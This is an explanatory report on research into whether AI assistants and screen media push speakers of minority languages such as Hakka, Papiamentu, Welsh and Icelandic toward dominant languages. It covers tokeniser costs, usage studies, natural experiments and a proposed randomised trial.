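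Languages that small have mostly been tested in single trials. *Может ли ИИ спасти вымирающий язык?* ("Can AI save a dying language?"), published by the Russian news site CNews in 2026, describes a trial with Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka peninsula in the Russian Far East with fewer than 2,500 speakers. A researcher at Kamchatka State University asked a chatbot to speak Koryak, and according to the article the result fell far short of headlines about AI rescuing endangered languages. The chatbot was apparently DeepSeek, which is listed among the article's keywords. The researcher started from how easily people attribute understanding to chatbots, as when some users grieved for a virtual friend in August 2025 after a developer updated its model.

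One trial is weak evidence about other languages or newer models. But the illusion is more dangerous in Koryak than in Russian, because a young person trying to learn Koryak from a chatbot can't tell real sentences from invented ones. If she posts the invented ones online, they may also end up in the next model's training data. Fluent speakers could spot them at once, but there are only a few, most of them probably old, and an audit of Koryak depends on their time.

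### What a sentence costs

A gap between languages can remain even when the answers are equally good, because the same request may cost more in one language than in another. Before an AI model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, strings of characters that were common in the text its developers built it from. A common English word is usually one token. A word from a language that was rare in that text breaks into several tokens, sometimes smaller than a single letter. Companies charge developers by the token and also limit the length of a conversation in tokens.

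Take an instruction that a clinic might send to a patient: "Take one tablet twice a day with food and do not stop until the packet is empty." It has 80 characters. By the usual rule of thumb of four characters per token in English, it comes to about 20 tokens. Burkert and colleagues measured how many more tokens each language needs per character than English does. For Khmer, the national language of Cambodia, the figure was 2.2 times with Google's tokeniser and about 13 times with the least efficient ones. If the Khmer version also has 80 characters, and a developer pays a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, the costs are:

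| Text | Tokens | Cost of sending it to a model 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | $10 |
| Khmer, Google's tokeniser | 44 | $22 |
| Khmer, least efficient tokeniser | about 260 | $130 |

The same difference limits how much text a model can take in at once. A 100,000-token limit allows about 400,000 characters of English but only about 31,000 of Khmer with the least efficient tokeniser. Someone asking about a long contract could reach the limit in Khmer but not in English.

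Extra tokens are mainly needed for scripts other than the Latin alphabet. Close European languages use about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English. Chinese, Japanese and Korean use 2.5 to 4.7 times as many, but a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so saying the same thing takes substantially fewer tokens than you would expect from those figures. This is also true of written Hakka, though characters that Mandarin does not use may break into more tokens.

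Burkert and colleagues could not compare what the same content costs in different languages, because their sentences differed between languages. The Hakka council can, because it has the same forty tasks in Mandarin and Hakka. Most companies report how many tokens each request used, so the council can add up the tokens for all the tasks in each language and divide one total by the other. It should do this for each product it is considering, because switching providers may cut the bill for a language more than negotiating the price would.

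## Whether speakers change language when they use AI

A Hakka speaker who gets worse answers or a larger bill when she uses an AI assistant in Hakka rather than Mandarin can put up with it, stop using the assistant, or start typing in Mandarin. She is switching if she types in Mandarin but would have preferred Hakka. The claim that AI speeds language loss depends on many speakers switching. Chang proposes that poorer AI performance in a language causes switching, but has no data. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies how well an assistant works in a minority language and measures how speakers respond. The closest work is a small study from the Caribbean.

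### Four languages and one chatbot

Most people in Curaçao and Aruba, two islands in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, use four languages. The local creole, spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, has between 250,000 and 350,000 speakers. It is in no immediate danger, since it is the main home language of 79% of people in Curaçao. Dutch is the language of administration and secondary school, universities teach in Dutch and English, and immigration and tourism brought Spanish. On Joshi's scale of language resources, English and Spanish are in the top class, Dutch is one class below, and Papiamentu is in class 1, near the bottom.

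Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) recruited students at the islands' two universities for *Beyond Bilingual* between April and June 2026, and 42 completed the study. Each student had two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, the first about studies and careers and the second about local food and traditions. The chatbot opened both in English. The researchers told the students that the chatbot did not know which language they preferred and that they could answer in any language. They instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of the student's latest message. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5 and 24 to Llama 4 Maverick.

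The students also reported which language they mainly use in different parts of their lives.

| Setting | Commonest language | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| With friends | Papiamentu/o | 83% |
| With family | Papiamentu/o | 74% |
| At university | Dutch | 60% |
| With AI | English | 67% |

English came first only when students used AI. Speaking Papiamentu to her mother and Dutch to her lecturers gives a student no obvious reason to write to a chatbot in English. Bush and colleagues suspect that students assume, correctly, that chatbots work best in English. Alternatively, students may have brought over a habit of reading and typing in English from the rest of the internet. In that case, improving chatbots' Papiamentu/o would not change much by itself.

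English also dominated both conversations, though less so when the topic was local culture. The table gives the average share of each student's messages.

| Messages in | Students | University topic | Culture topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or English | All 42 | 78% | 67% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish | All 42 | 15% | 24% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 18 with GPT-5.5 | 3% | 22% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 24 with Llama | 24% | 25% |

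The rise from 15% to 24% is weak evidence that the topic made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 8% of such studies. Nearly all of the rise came from the students who used GPT-5.5, and among them it was unlikely to be due to chance. But students got whichever model was available that day rather than one assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

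The figure also combines Papiamentu/o, which AI handles poorly, with Spanish, which it handles very well. That makes sense for Bush and colleagues' question, whether people use the languages of private life for private topics. It is less helpful for judging the effect of the coverage gap, because a rise in Spanish has nothing to do with poor coverage. Papiamentu/o accounts for at least part of the rise, since students often switched between it and English, in both directions, when they talked about food.

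The chatbot's Papiamentu/o was no better in the second conversation than in the first. The topic had changed, so the study shows that speakers' habit of choosing a language by domain carries over into chats with a machine. Twenty international medical students in Curaçao also varied their language by topic. They wrote 99% of their messages about university in English and 87% of those about food, with Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish among the languages they used instead.

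The study's design probably raised the share of English. People tend to answer in the language in which someone addresses them, and the chatbot always began in English. Everyone also talked about university first and culture second, so the students may have used more Papiamentu/o in the second conversation partly because they had learned that the chatbot would switch languages with them, an effect that would have occurred whatever the topic.

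The participants were also unusual. They were students at universities that teach partly in English, so they write it comfortably, and 60% of them used AI every day. An older shopkeeper in Willemstad might answer in Papiamentu throughout, or give up. Of the 64 people who began the first conversation, 22 never finished the study. If some of them left because the chatbot's Papiamentu/o annoyed them, the results understate the problem. The conversations also had no practical consequences. Someone asking about a prescription has a stronger reason than a student chatting about stew to choose the language the chatbot handles better.

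One exploratory result fits the idea that people learn to switch. Students who rated themselves one point more familiar with AI, on a five-point scale, changed language about 1.3 fewer times over the two conversations. These students may have found that English gets better answers, or they may simply like English. The estimate comes from 35 people and counts every change of language between consecutive messages, so a switch from English to Papiamentu/o counts the same as the reverse.

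In their questionnaire, Bush and colleagues asked students how often they change language because they believe the chatbot performs better in certain languages, and how often they do so because it has answered badly. They published only the average over seven questions about language habits, 2.9 out of 5, so readers can't tell how often students switch for either reason.

### Expecting a system to fail

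People may avoid a language without ever seeing an assistant fail in it. In 2023 Yunjae Choi, Minha Lee and Sangsu Lee studied how multilingual people interact with conversational agents. According to Bush and colleagues, participants treated the agents as if they knew only one language, avoided languages they did not expect an agent to handle, and adapted how they spoke after an exchange had gone wrong. Zhu and Zhao describe the study as a participatory design workshop, in which the people who would use a product help to design it. A workshop is well suited to finding out why people avoid a language, but not to estimating how many do.

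If expectations matter this much, they can continue to affect which language people use after the fault that caused them is fixed. Someone whose phone misheard her Hakka in 2023 may never try again, and an audit that finds excellent Hakka support in 2027 would not detect this.

Even speakers of a well-supported language can expect AI to work better in English. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that 95% of chatbot users write to chatbots in Italian and 52% also use English. English was used by 57% of graduates and 38% of other users. When 529 users explained their choice of language, the most common answer, given by 207, was that it depended on the situation. These users often chose English for work and Italian for personal matters, and they associated English with more reliable results, especially for making images. Another 95 strongly preferred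 Italian because it was their native language.

An Italian designer who writes an image prompt in English because she expects a better picture may be switching languages, if she would rather have written it in Italian. A colleague who writes in English because his clients read English is not switching, but both would give the same answer in a survey. The Italian figures also suggest that people can use English for some things for years without using their own language any less for everything else, though Italian has the support of a state and tens of millions of speakers.

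### What usage logs show

Companies that run chatbots can see which languages people actually type. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, all with at least five conversations.

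In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mostly in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often each language appeared with how well AI models scored in it on a multilingual exam. Most languages with an average score below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and above that level use rose with the score. African languages, which averaged 41% on the exam, were almost absent.

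Switching would produce this pattern, but so would the exclusion of people who don't know English. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, 200 of whom know English. Of these, 30% use the chatbot, all in English by choice. The language gap keeps use among the other 800 to 5%, all in their own language. Then 60% of the 100 users write in English, although only 20% of adults know it and nobody has switched.

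School may also explain some of the English. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, and its share was higher in poorer ones. A Kenyan pupil who pastes in an exercise set in English is writing in the language of her school, a domain her home language had probably lost before she was born. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim. They note that models have improved in many languages since 2024, so their thresholds describe the chatbots of that year.

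### The Microsoft study of 147 countries

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), another group at Microsoft, tried to measure how much language keeps people from using AI at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, they estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies. In 2025 the share was 9.9% where a low-resource language dominates and 21.3% elsewhere.

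Most of that difference has little to do with language, because the countries where low-resource languages dominate also tend to be poorer. When the researchers adjusted for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population, the gap shrank from 11.4 points to 2.1, with an uncertainty range of about 0.4 to 3.8. They describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, since 2.1 is about a fifth of the 10.0% of people who use AI in these countries. As a share of the 12.1% the model predicts would use it if the language were better resourced, the shortfall is about 17%.

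The estimate is somewhat fragile. Four statistical methods gave gaps between 1.7 and 2.3 points, and for two of them the range of uncertainty includes zero. Few countries with well-resourced languages resemble Malawi or Laos in wealth and infrastructure, so after weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to only about 21 countries. The 2024 gap was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the gap did not clearly change between the two years.

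The country labels are also doubtful. Misra and colleagues used GPT-5 to pick out each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and then looked it up in lists of high-resource and mid-resource languages. A country whose language was on neither list became a low-resource country by default. Some of the results are odd:

- Indonesia is low-resource, although the researchers list Indonesian as a mid-resource language. The Factbook calls it Bahasa Indonesia, and a mismatch of names may have sent it to the default group.
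- Paraguay is high-resource, presumably because of Spanish, although most Paraguayans speak Guarani, which the researchers give as an example of a low-resource language.
- Haiti is high-resource, presumably because of French, although nearly everyone there speaks Haitian Creole and far fewer speak French.
- Nigeria and Kenya are high-resource and Ghana is low-resource, although English is an official language in all three.

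Labels like those for Paraguay and Haiti put many speakers of low-resource languages in the comparison group, which would normally make the gap look smaller than it is. Misra and colleagues also report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps. The labels therefore probably did not cause the gap, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

Even with perfect labels, the study would be evidence of exclusion from AI, not of language switching, because it measures whether people use AI, in any language. A Guarani speaker counts as a user whether she asks her questions in Spanish or Guarani, so switching would not lower a country's share of AI users. The 2.1 points represent about two adults in every hundred who do not use AI but might if it worked in their language. Some of them may not use it for reasons the adjustment misses, such as low literacy, which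 the researchers mention but did not control for.

The study also provides little evidence about minority languages because it assigns each country one language. Icelandic and Maltese count as low-resource, but Welsh and Breton are left out because the United Kingdom and France are classed as high-resource countries.

### When Google Search arrived in Setswana

If poor support for a language keeps its speakers from using a technology or pushes them to use it in another language, good support should lead more of them to use it in their own. An economist was able to test this in South Africa, where Google's search page became available in Setswana in late 2010. A professor at the University of Botswana had developed the Setswana version for Botswana, where about 80% of people speak the language, so a surge of interest in South Africa did not cause its release there.

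Quast (2016), in *Making the Next Billion Demand Access*, compared Setswana speakers with other South Africans in a national household survey from 2008, 2010 and 2012. After the launch, Setswana speakers became 1.2 percentage points more likely, relative to everyone else, to live in a household that had paid for internet access in the past month, and 2.4 points more likely to own a computer. Quast concludes that people come online when they can do so in their own language.

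His own breakdown by language casts doubt on this. Here is the share of adults who owned a computer.

| First language | 2010 | 2012 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setswana | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.5 |
| Sepedi | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.9 |
| Sesotho | 4.6% | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| All languages except Setswana | 4.2% | 6.3% | 2.2 |

Sepedi and Sesotho are closely related to Setswana, and computer ownership rose more among their speakers than among Setswana speakers, though the launch of a Setswana page doesn't explain that rise. The Setswana effect therefore disappears when Setswana speakers are compared with these two groups. Something else probably increased ownership in all three groups, perhaps rising incomes or cheaper laptops in the places where they live.

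The result for internet spending is even less reliable. The published shares correspond to about 6 Setswana speakers out of 1,600 in 2010 and 19 out of 1,800 in 2012, so the result depends on a few households. The comparison group also contains an obvious error. According to the data, 54% of Tshivenda speakers lived in households that paid for internet access in 2010, compared with none in 2008 or 2012. This inflates the other languages' figure just before the launch and makes Setswana's later gain look bigger. When Quast compared the same people over time, the estimate fell from 1.2 points to 0.7.

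Quast also found that searches containing the Setswana word *thuso* ("help") went from zero before the launch to widespread afterwards. This is the only part of the study that looks at which language people used, and it is encouraging. But it covers only one word, and it does not show whether the people typing it had previously searched in English or had not searched at all. Only a switch from English would be evidence that better support reverses switching.

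### Offering Welsh without being asked

Many young people in Wales who can speak Welsh use English anyway, much as bilinguals in the Basque Country use Spanish. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *The use of Welsh among children and young people* (2025) reports on a questionnaire answered by 1,612 people aged 11 to 21 in early 2024. Just over 40% called themselves fluent in Welsh.

Only 17% said they always or mainly used Welsh with health services such as a doctor or dentist, but 39% said they would accept a medical appointment in Welsh if offered one. The Commissioner calls this an active offer, meaning that the patient does not have to ask. If it was not obvious that a service was available in Welsh, 75% would not ask for it, mostly because they did not want to be a nuisance or cause awkwardness.

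The two health figures come from somewhat different groups. Respondents of all ages answered the question about an offer, but only the older ones, at most 260 people, answered the question about the language they now use with health services. The older group had more fluent speakers, so this difference in respondents probably does not exaggerate the gap. Among the older respondents, 28% said they would be likely to use Welsh with health services if it were easily available, and another 25% said they might.

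These answers are all intentions. When the questionnaire asked about people's last use of a service, many said they had not taken up an offer of Welsh. Schools and youth groups passed the questionnaire on, and people who care about Welsh may have been keener to fill it in. So an active offer probably raises the use of Welsh, but by less than the difference between 17% and 39%.

Young people used more English online than with family and friends, even if they had learned Welsh at home. In that group, 76% texted Welsh-speaking family and friends in Welsh at least as much as in English, but only 48% used Welsh that much when writing content for the internet. Their reasons included that English was easier, that their friends used it and that it reached more people, and some mentioned problems with autocorrect. According to the Welsh Language Commissioner, many also assume that using Welsh online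 is difficult or impossible when it often isn't. Expectations that lag behind the technology in the same way could keep a Hakka speaker from trying an improved assistant.

Most assistants will answer in Welsh if someone writes to them in Welsh, but they don't tell users that they can. The chatbot in Curaçao was worse, because it greeted everyone in English. An assistant that opened in Welsh, or in both languages, might raise the use of Welsh even if its grammar didn't improve, and a council could test this cheaply.

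### What a test of the Hakka proposition needs

To test the proposition, Chang suggests observing whether people finish their tasks, how long they take, how often they switch languages because of the system's limitations, and whether they keep using the minority language afterward. He would study fluent speakers, heritage learners and beginners separately, because a beginner may switch to Mandarin because her own Hakka is limited, however good the assistant is.

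A randomised trial could do most of this. Researchers would recruit adults who speak both Hakka and Mandarin well and who say in advance that they would like an assistant in Hakka. They would randomly assign half to an assistant with the best Hakka available and half to one that differs only in having worse Hakka, for instance because an older model handles that language. Because assignment is random, the first group would show what the second would have done, on average, if its assistant had spoken better Hakka.

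The Caribbean and Welsh studies suggest some details for the trial's design. The assistant should greet people in both languages, in random order. The tasks should have a result that people care about, such as dictating a message or finding out when a clinic opens, but a wrong answer should not be able to hurt anyone. Researchers should count everyone who begins, including those who give up halfway, and record giving up separately from moving to Mandarin, because giving up is exclusion rather than language switching. Afterwards, they should explain to all participants what the trial compared.

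A few weeks later, the researchers should give both groups the better assistant. If the people who started with the assistant that was poor at Hakka still write in Mandarin, their habit has continued after the problem was fixed. This second stage matters more for language shift than the first, because a bilingual who returns to Hakka as soon as the assistant handles it well has lost very little.

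How many people would this take? Nobody knows how large the effect is, but the figures from Curaçao and Aruba give a scale. Suppose people write 15% of their messages in Hakka with the poor assistant and 24% with the good one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of seeing one that is. If every message were independent of the others, the number of messages needed in each group would be

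(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.24 − 0.15)² ≈ 300

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two risks, the middle bracket measures how much the messages vary, and the denominator is the squared difference between the groups.

Messages from the same person tend to be in the same language, so eleven messages from one person provide much less information than one message each from eleven people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of messages by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of messages per person and r is the correlation between two messages from the same person. Bush and colleagues' students sent about 11 messages each. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, so each group needs 1,800 messages, or about 164 people.

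| Correlation within a person | Messages per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 164 |
| 0.8 | 2,700 | 246 |

The 0.5 correlation between one person's messages is a guess, but a high correlation is likely because the typical student in Curaçao and Aruba changed language no more than once or twice in a conversation, and many never did. Longer conversations would barely help, since a correlation of 0.5 would still require 152 people per group even if each person sent a hundred messages. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people, with about 490 per group needed to tell 15% from 20%.

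A trial with two groups of 164 needs 328 people to complete it. If a third drop out, as they did in the Caribbean study, researchers would have to recruit about 500. That is feasible in Hakka, Welsh or Papiamentu, but not in a language like Neko, where 328 people would be half of all the speakers. Having each person try both assistants would reduce the number needed, but what they learned from the first would affect how they used the second, and the trial is meant to detect that lasting effect.

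Companies could run larger tests at little cost. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. A company that improves its Hakka speech recognition could instead switch it on for a random half of the users who have chosen Hakka in their settings, then compare how much Hakka each half speaks to it over the following months. Random assignment would avoid the problem that spoiled the Setswana comparison, where other groups were changing at the same time for unrelated reasons. Before asking for the data, the company would need the users' consent and, for a small community, probably the community's as well.

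## Whether another language on screens weakens the first

A Hakka speaker who types to an assistant in Mandarin may still speak Hakka at dinner. AI would speed language shift only if people also began using the screen language with each other, and nobody has yet tested whether that happens with chatbots. Television, computer games and online video brought foreign languages into homes long before chatbots did, and researchers have studied whether people learned those languages and whether their own weakened.

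### Italian television in Albania

In 1957 Italy's public broadcaster built a transmitter in Puglia, in south-eastern Italy, and its signal accidentally reached parts of Albania. Albania was a communist dictatorship that kept out foreign books, films and newspapers and forbade people to emigrate. Its only television channel ran for four hours a day, alternating propaganda with a few films that it repeated continuously. Once television sets became common in the 1970s, many Albanians watched Italian entertainment instead, and they kept watching after the government banned it in 1973.

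Argan and Cheysson (2024), in *Plurilingualism and Brain Drain*, used the accident as an experiment. Hills blocked the signal in some municipalities but not others nearby, so they compared places within the same district, allowing for elevation, ruggedness and distance from Italy. Their data came from a 2005 survey in which 11,040 adults reported which foreign languages they had known in 1990. Where the signal covered a whole municipality, the share who knew at least some Italian was 7 percentage points higher than where there was no signal (margin of error roughly 0.5 to 13.5). That is a large difference, because only 5.3% of all respondents knew any Italian. The signal made no detectable difference to knowledge of English, Greek or other languages. If the places it reached had simply been better educated, more people there would probably have known those languages too.

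So people can learn a language from a screen without any interaction. The survey did not measure the viewers' Albanian, but there is little reason to think it suffered, because everyone they could talk to spoke Albanian, and their schools and government used it. Treating the result as evidence of language loss means assuming that each gain in Italian weakened their Albanian.

Italian television did have one effect that could harm a small language. After Albania's borders opened in 1990, people with a university-educated sibling were 24 percentage points more likely to emigrate if they came from a municipality with full coverage of Italian television. Argan and Cheysson found no effect on emigration in the population as a whole. Albanian had millions of speakers and could spare some graduates, but a language with a few thousand speakers might lose most of its teachers and writers this way.

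### The Icelandic project

Iceland had only about 330,000 people in the mid-2010s, but Icelandic was the language of its government, schools and nearly all its workplaces. Even so, newspapers reported that children knew some words only in English and spoke English to one another at play. From 2016 to 2019, the linguists Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir and Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson of the University of Iceland led a project called Modeling the Linguistic Consequences of Digital Language Contact (MoLiCoDiLaCo) to find out whether English on screens was changing Icelandic. The team chose Iceland partly because nobody could blame a decline there on a hostile government.

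According to MoLiCoDiLaCo's *Final report, 2020*, the team sent an online survey to 5,000 randomly selected people aged 3 to 98 and interviewed 240 of those who answered. An article in *Íslenskt mál og almenn málfræði* (2020) reports that among the 1,615 respondents aged 13 or over, those over 30 encountered English or Icelandic on screens mainly through television, and younger people more through the internet.

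The part on children is the most relevant to language shift. *Contact without Contact* (Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey, which went to 1,500 children aged 3 to 12. Of these, 724 took part, mostly through their parents. Parents reported how often the child heard, read, spoke and wrote each language, and how much the child used phones, tablets and computers. They also marked which of 30 words, five of them invented, the child understood and could use.

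The researchers then invited 106 of these children for several hours of testing, choosing some with little exposure to English, some with an average amount and some with a lot. They gave the younger ones vocabulary tests in both languages, had them produce plurals, past tenses and other Icelandic forms, and recorded them talking. Parents went through a typical day and estimated how long the child spent on each activity and in which language.

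On average, children spent 90 minutes a day on English and 519 on Icelandic. English made up about 14% of the total, but its share ranged from nothing to 52% and rose with age. Most of the English was listening, watching or reading rather than speaking or writing. Children who spent more time on English also tended to spend more on Icelandic. This is weak evidence, because parents who overestimate one figure may overestimate the other. But an hour of English need not replace an hour of Icelandic, since it may replace time when the child would have used neither language.

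| What the researchers measured | What went with more English or more screen use |
|---|---|
| English vocabulary | Larger, especially if the child was interested in English |
| Icelandic vocabulary, marked by parents or older children | Slightly smaller with more device use, in whatever language; no link with English |
| Icelandic vocabulary, tested in person | No link with English |
| Icelandic subjunctive | Less standard use with more English from screens |
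| Recorded Icelandic speech | Shorter utterances and fewer different words |

Children who had more English on screens clearly had better English. Each extra 10 percentage points of English in a child's day was associated with a score roughly 3 to 6 points higher on an English vocabulary test, where native speakers average 100. Some of the youngest children spoke English with no Icelandic accent.

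The link with Icelandic vocabulary was much weaker. Parents' education mattered more than device use, and all the factors in the survey together explained only about 3% of the differences between children, compared with 26% for English vocabulary. In the tests, children who knew more English words also knew more Icelandic ones. This association weakened with age, which may mean that the two languages begin to compete.

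The subjunctive is the clearest sign of change in the grammar. Icelandic uses this set of verb forms for things that people wish, suppose or report, much as English uses "were" in "if I were you". Some speakers had already begun to use ordinary forms instead. The project drew on the linguist Charles Yang's theory that a child who hears two ways of saying the same thing gradually settles on the one with the greater number of clear examples. On this theory, a form that speakers already use inconsistently is the easiest to lose, because a child who hears a little less Icelandic may not meet enough examples of it.

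Chance could also explain the result, since the team tested many features of Icelandic. But people aged 16 to 20 who used a lot of English were also more willing to accept non-traditional uses of the subjunctive, which makes chance a less likely explanation. MoLiCoDiLaCo concluded that heavy exposure to English can speed up changes already under way, but found no clear evidence that it had started new ones.

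Sigurjónsdóttir and Nowenstein (2021), in *Language acquisition in the digital age*, reported the shorter utterances and smaller range of words, but they found no large-scale effect on Icelandic. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a child who talks little may spend more time watching videos.

The project could also have missed modest effects. A study of 106 children will usually detect a link only if it accounts for at least 7% or so of the differences between them. The survey analysis covered 632 children and could detect much weaker links, but it relied on parents marking lists of words. It is safe to conclude that English did not seriously damage the average child's Icelandic, but it may have done slight damage.

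### Why Iceland does not settle the matter

The analysis of English's effects on vocabulary covered only children whose parents said they were growing up mostly monolingual. They heard Icelandic from their parents, their teachers and nearly everyone they met. In the Hakka family, the girl hears Mandarin from her parents and teachers, and may hear Hakka for only an hour a day, from her grandmother. If screen time replaced half an hour a day of Icelandic or Hakka, an average Icelandic child would hear 6% less Icelandic, while the Hakka girl would hear half as much Hakka.

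The project reported nothing on Icelandic Sign Language, a minority language in Iceland. It has 200 to 300 native signers, and its number of users is falling even though a 2011 law secured its status. Rannveig Sverrisdóttir, in a talk summarised in the University of Iceland's *Breytingar, viðhorf og veruleiki*, attributes the decline partly to negative beliefs about sign languages and does not mention screens. Still, a study of children who sign would be closer to the situation of most endangered languages than a study of children who speak the language of the state.

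The project measured children's exposure to English at the time, not their cumulative exposure over the years. In a chapter of *Frændafundur 11* (edited by Jónsson and Árnadóttir, 2023), Sigurjónsdóttir reports that 58% of the children aged 3 to 5 had started using phones or tablets by the age of two. Those children are now in or near their teens, and testing them again would show whether small differences have grown.

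Vocabulary and grammar tests also don't measure which language people choose to speak, which matters most for language shift. The Hakka-speaking son in Taiwan speaks Hakka well but still speaks Mandarin to his daughter. A child can likewise score perfectly in Icelandic and choose English with her friends. In the survey, 29% of the 10- to 12-year-olds agreed that they used English when playing with friends. That is closer to a measure of shift than any test score, but there is no earlier figure to show whether the habit is growing. It is also unknown whether the children keep using English when they stop playing.

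The team collected data on the children between July 2017 and May 2019, more than three years before chatbots reached the general public. Most of the English that children encountered then was one-way. The team expected interactive uses such as games to bring children into closer contact with English than television does, and talking to an assistant is more interactive than most games. Sigurjónsdóttir also reports that voice assistants did not work in Icelandic and that families who had them usually set them to English. The project did not measure how those assistants affected the way families talked at home.

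### Evidence and arguments since 2020

The project's researchers have kept to their conclusion. In *Perceived threats to the future of Icelandic*, Nowenstein and Sigurjónsdóttir write that people in Iceland still assume, without scientific evidence, that English on screens causes poor Icelandic. They add that public concern has partly shifted to the use of English between native Icelanders and immigrants. In an earlier summary, they say that Icelanders should not treat growing multilingualism as a threat to Icelandic unless they define the language's future by traditional ideas of correctness. Whether it is a threat is partly a judgement about what is worth keeping, so the evidence about children's Icelandic cannot settle the question.

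The concern about immigrants has some basis. By January 2021, first-generation immigrants made up 15.5% of Iceland's population. Sigurjónsdóttir cites research by Elín Thordardottir showing that Icelandic becomes the strongest language of only a minority of young people who learn it as a second language. Some still know more English than Icelandic after six years in the country. Einarsdóttir, Nowenstein and Hafsteinsdóttir found that bilingual preschoolers lagged further behind in Icelandic than studies in larger language communities would predict, and called the findings extremely serious, according to the University of Iceland.

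Screens may contribute to this indirectly. Another study from the project suggests that native and immigrant children in Iceland prefer to speak English with each other. They can do so only because both groups already know some, and many Icelandic children learn English from games and videos before school teaches it. If so, English on screens gives an Icelandic child another language to use when a classmate's Icelandic is weak, without making her own Icelandic worse. The classmate then has less reason to improve their Icelandic. Mandarin would have the same effect in a Hakka-speaking village, except that every child would already know it from school.

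Researchers elsewhere in Scandinavia have also found children using English when they didn't need to. In *Young learners' receptive L2 English vocabulary knowledge* (2025), Gyllstad, Sundqvist and colleagues tested 61 Norwegian first-graders at the start of English lessons and found that they already recognised about 850 English word families on average (a word family is a word and its related forms). The researchers also cite a study of Swedish five-year-olds who regularly spoke English to one another during play, although they could have used Swedish.

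A Swedish study from 2025 found more damage than the Icelandic one. The psychologist Anett Sundqvist and her colleagues tested the vocabulary and grammar of 89 five-year-olds and asked their parents what the children watched (Linköping University, 2025). Those who watched a lot in English tended to have poorer Swedish. But the English programmes were consistently of lower educational quality, and Sundqvist suspects that parents sit and talk with their children less when the programme is in English. Either could explain the result even if English itself does no harm. Most of the children were within the normal range, and most had well-educated parents, so Sundqvist thinks the differences would be larger in a more typical group.

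The Swedish study looked at one age and at what children watched, while the Icelandic one looked at ages 3 to 12 and all kinds of English, and these differences could matter. Neither study followed children over time, so neither can rule out that families who talk less to their children also give them more English videos. A parent who wants to act on the Swedish study could start by watching with the child, since that would help under any of these explanations.

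People who work with children are still concerned. In September 2026 the speech therapist Tinna Tómasdóttir asked in an Icelandic newspaper what was happening to children's vocabulary, in *Hvað ef internetið lokaði kl.18?* ("What if the internet closed at 6 p.m.?"). After nearly fourteen years as a therapist, she may notice a change before researchers do, but she mostly sees children who have difficulties, and her impression cannot show what changed or why. Some academics are more pessimistic than the project's researchers. *National Language in a Globalised World* (2024), a study that interviewed 44 adolescents in Iceland, starts from the premise that many societies with a national language are already shifting to English.

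Evidence from the Faroe Islands, a Danish territory between Iceland and Norway, suggests that a new language may first displace another second language. Faroese people have long used Danish alongside Faroese. In a 2019 survey by Sigurjónsdóttir, people aged 20 to 40 spoke more English than Danish in daily life, while older people still spoke more Danish. Both groups mostly spoke Faroese. The survey had only 32 respondents, but a separate study of 16- to 29-year-olds also found less Danish and more English than among older people. The students in Curaçao and Aruba who write to chatbots in English may likewise be giving up Dutch more than Papiamentu. Iceland had no such widely used second language, so any English that people speak there is more likely to replace Icelandic.

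### Does broadcasting in a minority language help?

Joshua Fishman, who devised the original scale of language disruption, doubted that putting a language on screens would strengthen it. He put mass media near the top of his scale, with government and higher education, and advised communities to secure the language at home before spending effort on any of these. A broadcaster can reach a whole region, but it cannot answer a child who tries a sentence in Hakka. A girl who watches Hakka cartoons but whose family speaks Mandarin at home will understand more Hakka, but she will have nobody to speak it with and will not raise her own children in it.

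By the same reasoning, if Hakka television cannot restore Hakka without the family's help, Mandarin television should not be able to remove Hakka while the family still speaks it. But Mandarin programmes have an advantage because they reinforce what the child hears at school and in shops, while a child watching Hakka programmes often hears no Hakka elsewhere.

Researchers have found it hard to test Fishman's view. *The Role of Unique Minority Language Media in Language Maintenance* (Volgger and Röggla, 2024) reviews the field and finds broad agreement that it is hard to prove how minority-language media affect a language's survival. Most people who listen to Basque radio already speak Basque and care about it, so a survey that finds listeners speaking more Basque than others shows very little about the radio's effect.

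Volgger and Röggla use the media scholar Mike Cormack's three levels at which media can support a language. At the first, a newspaper or station gives people a place to use the language and develops words for new things. At the second, it motivates people to use the language, for instance by providing material for schools. At the third, it promotes the language directly, which Cormack considered the most important and the hardest. Volgger and Röggla interviewed seven senior people at six outlets in Basque, Ladin (spoken in the Italian Alps) and Upper Sorbian (spoken in eastern Germany). Most of what the interviewees described belongs to the first level, because their audiences already speak the language. They have a stake in the answer, but they were modest about what they achieve.

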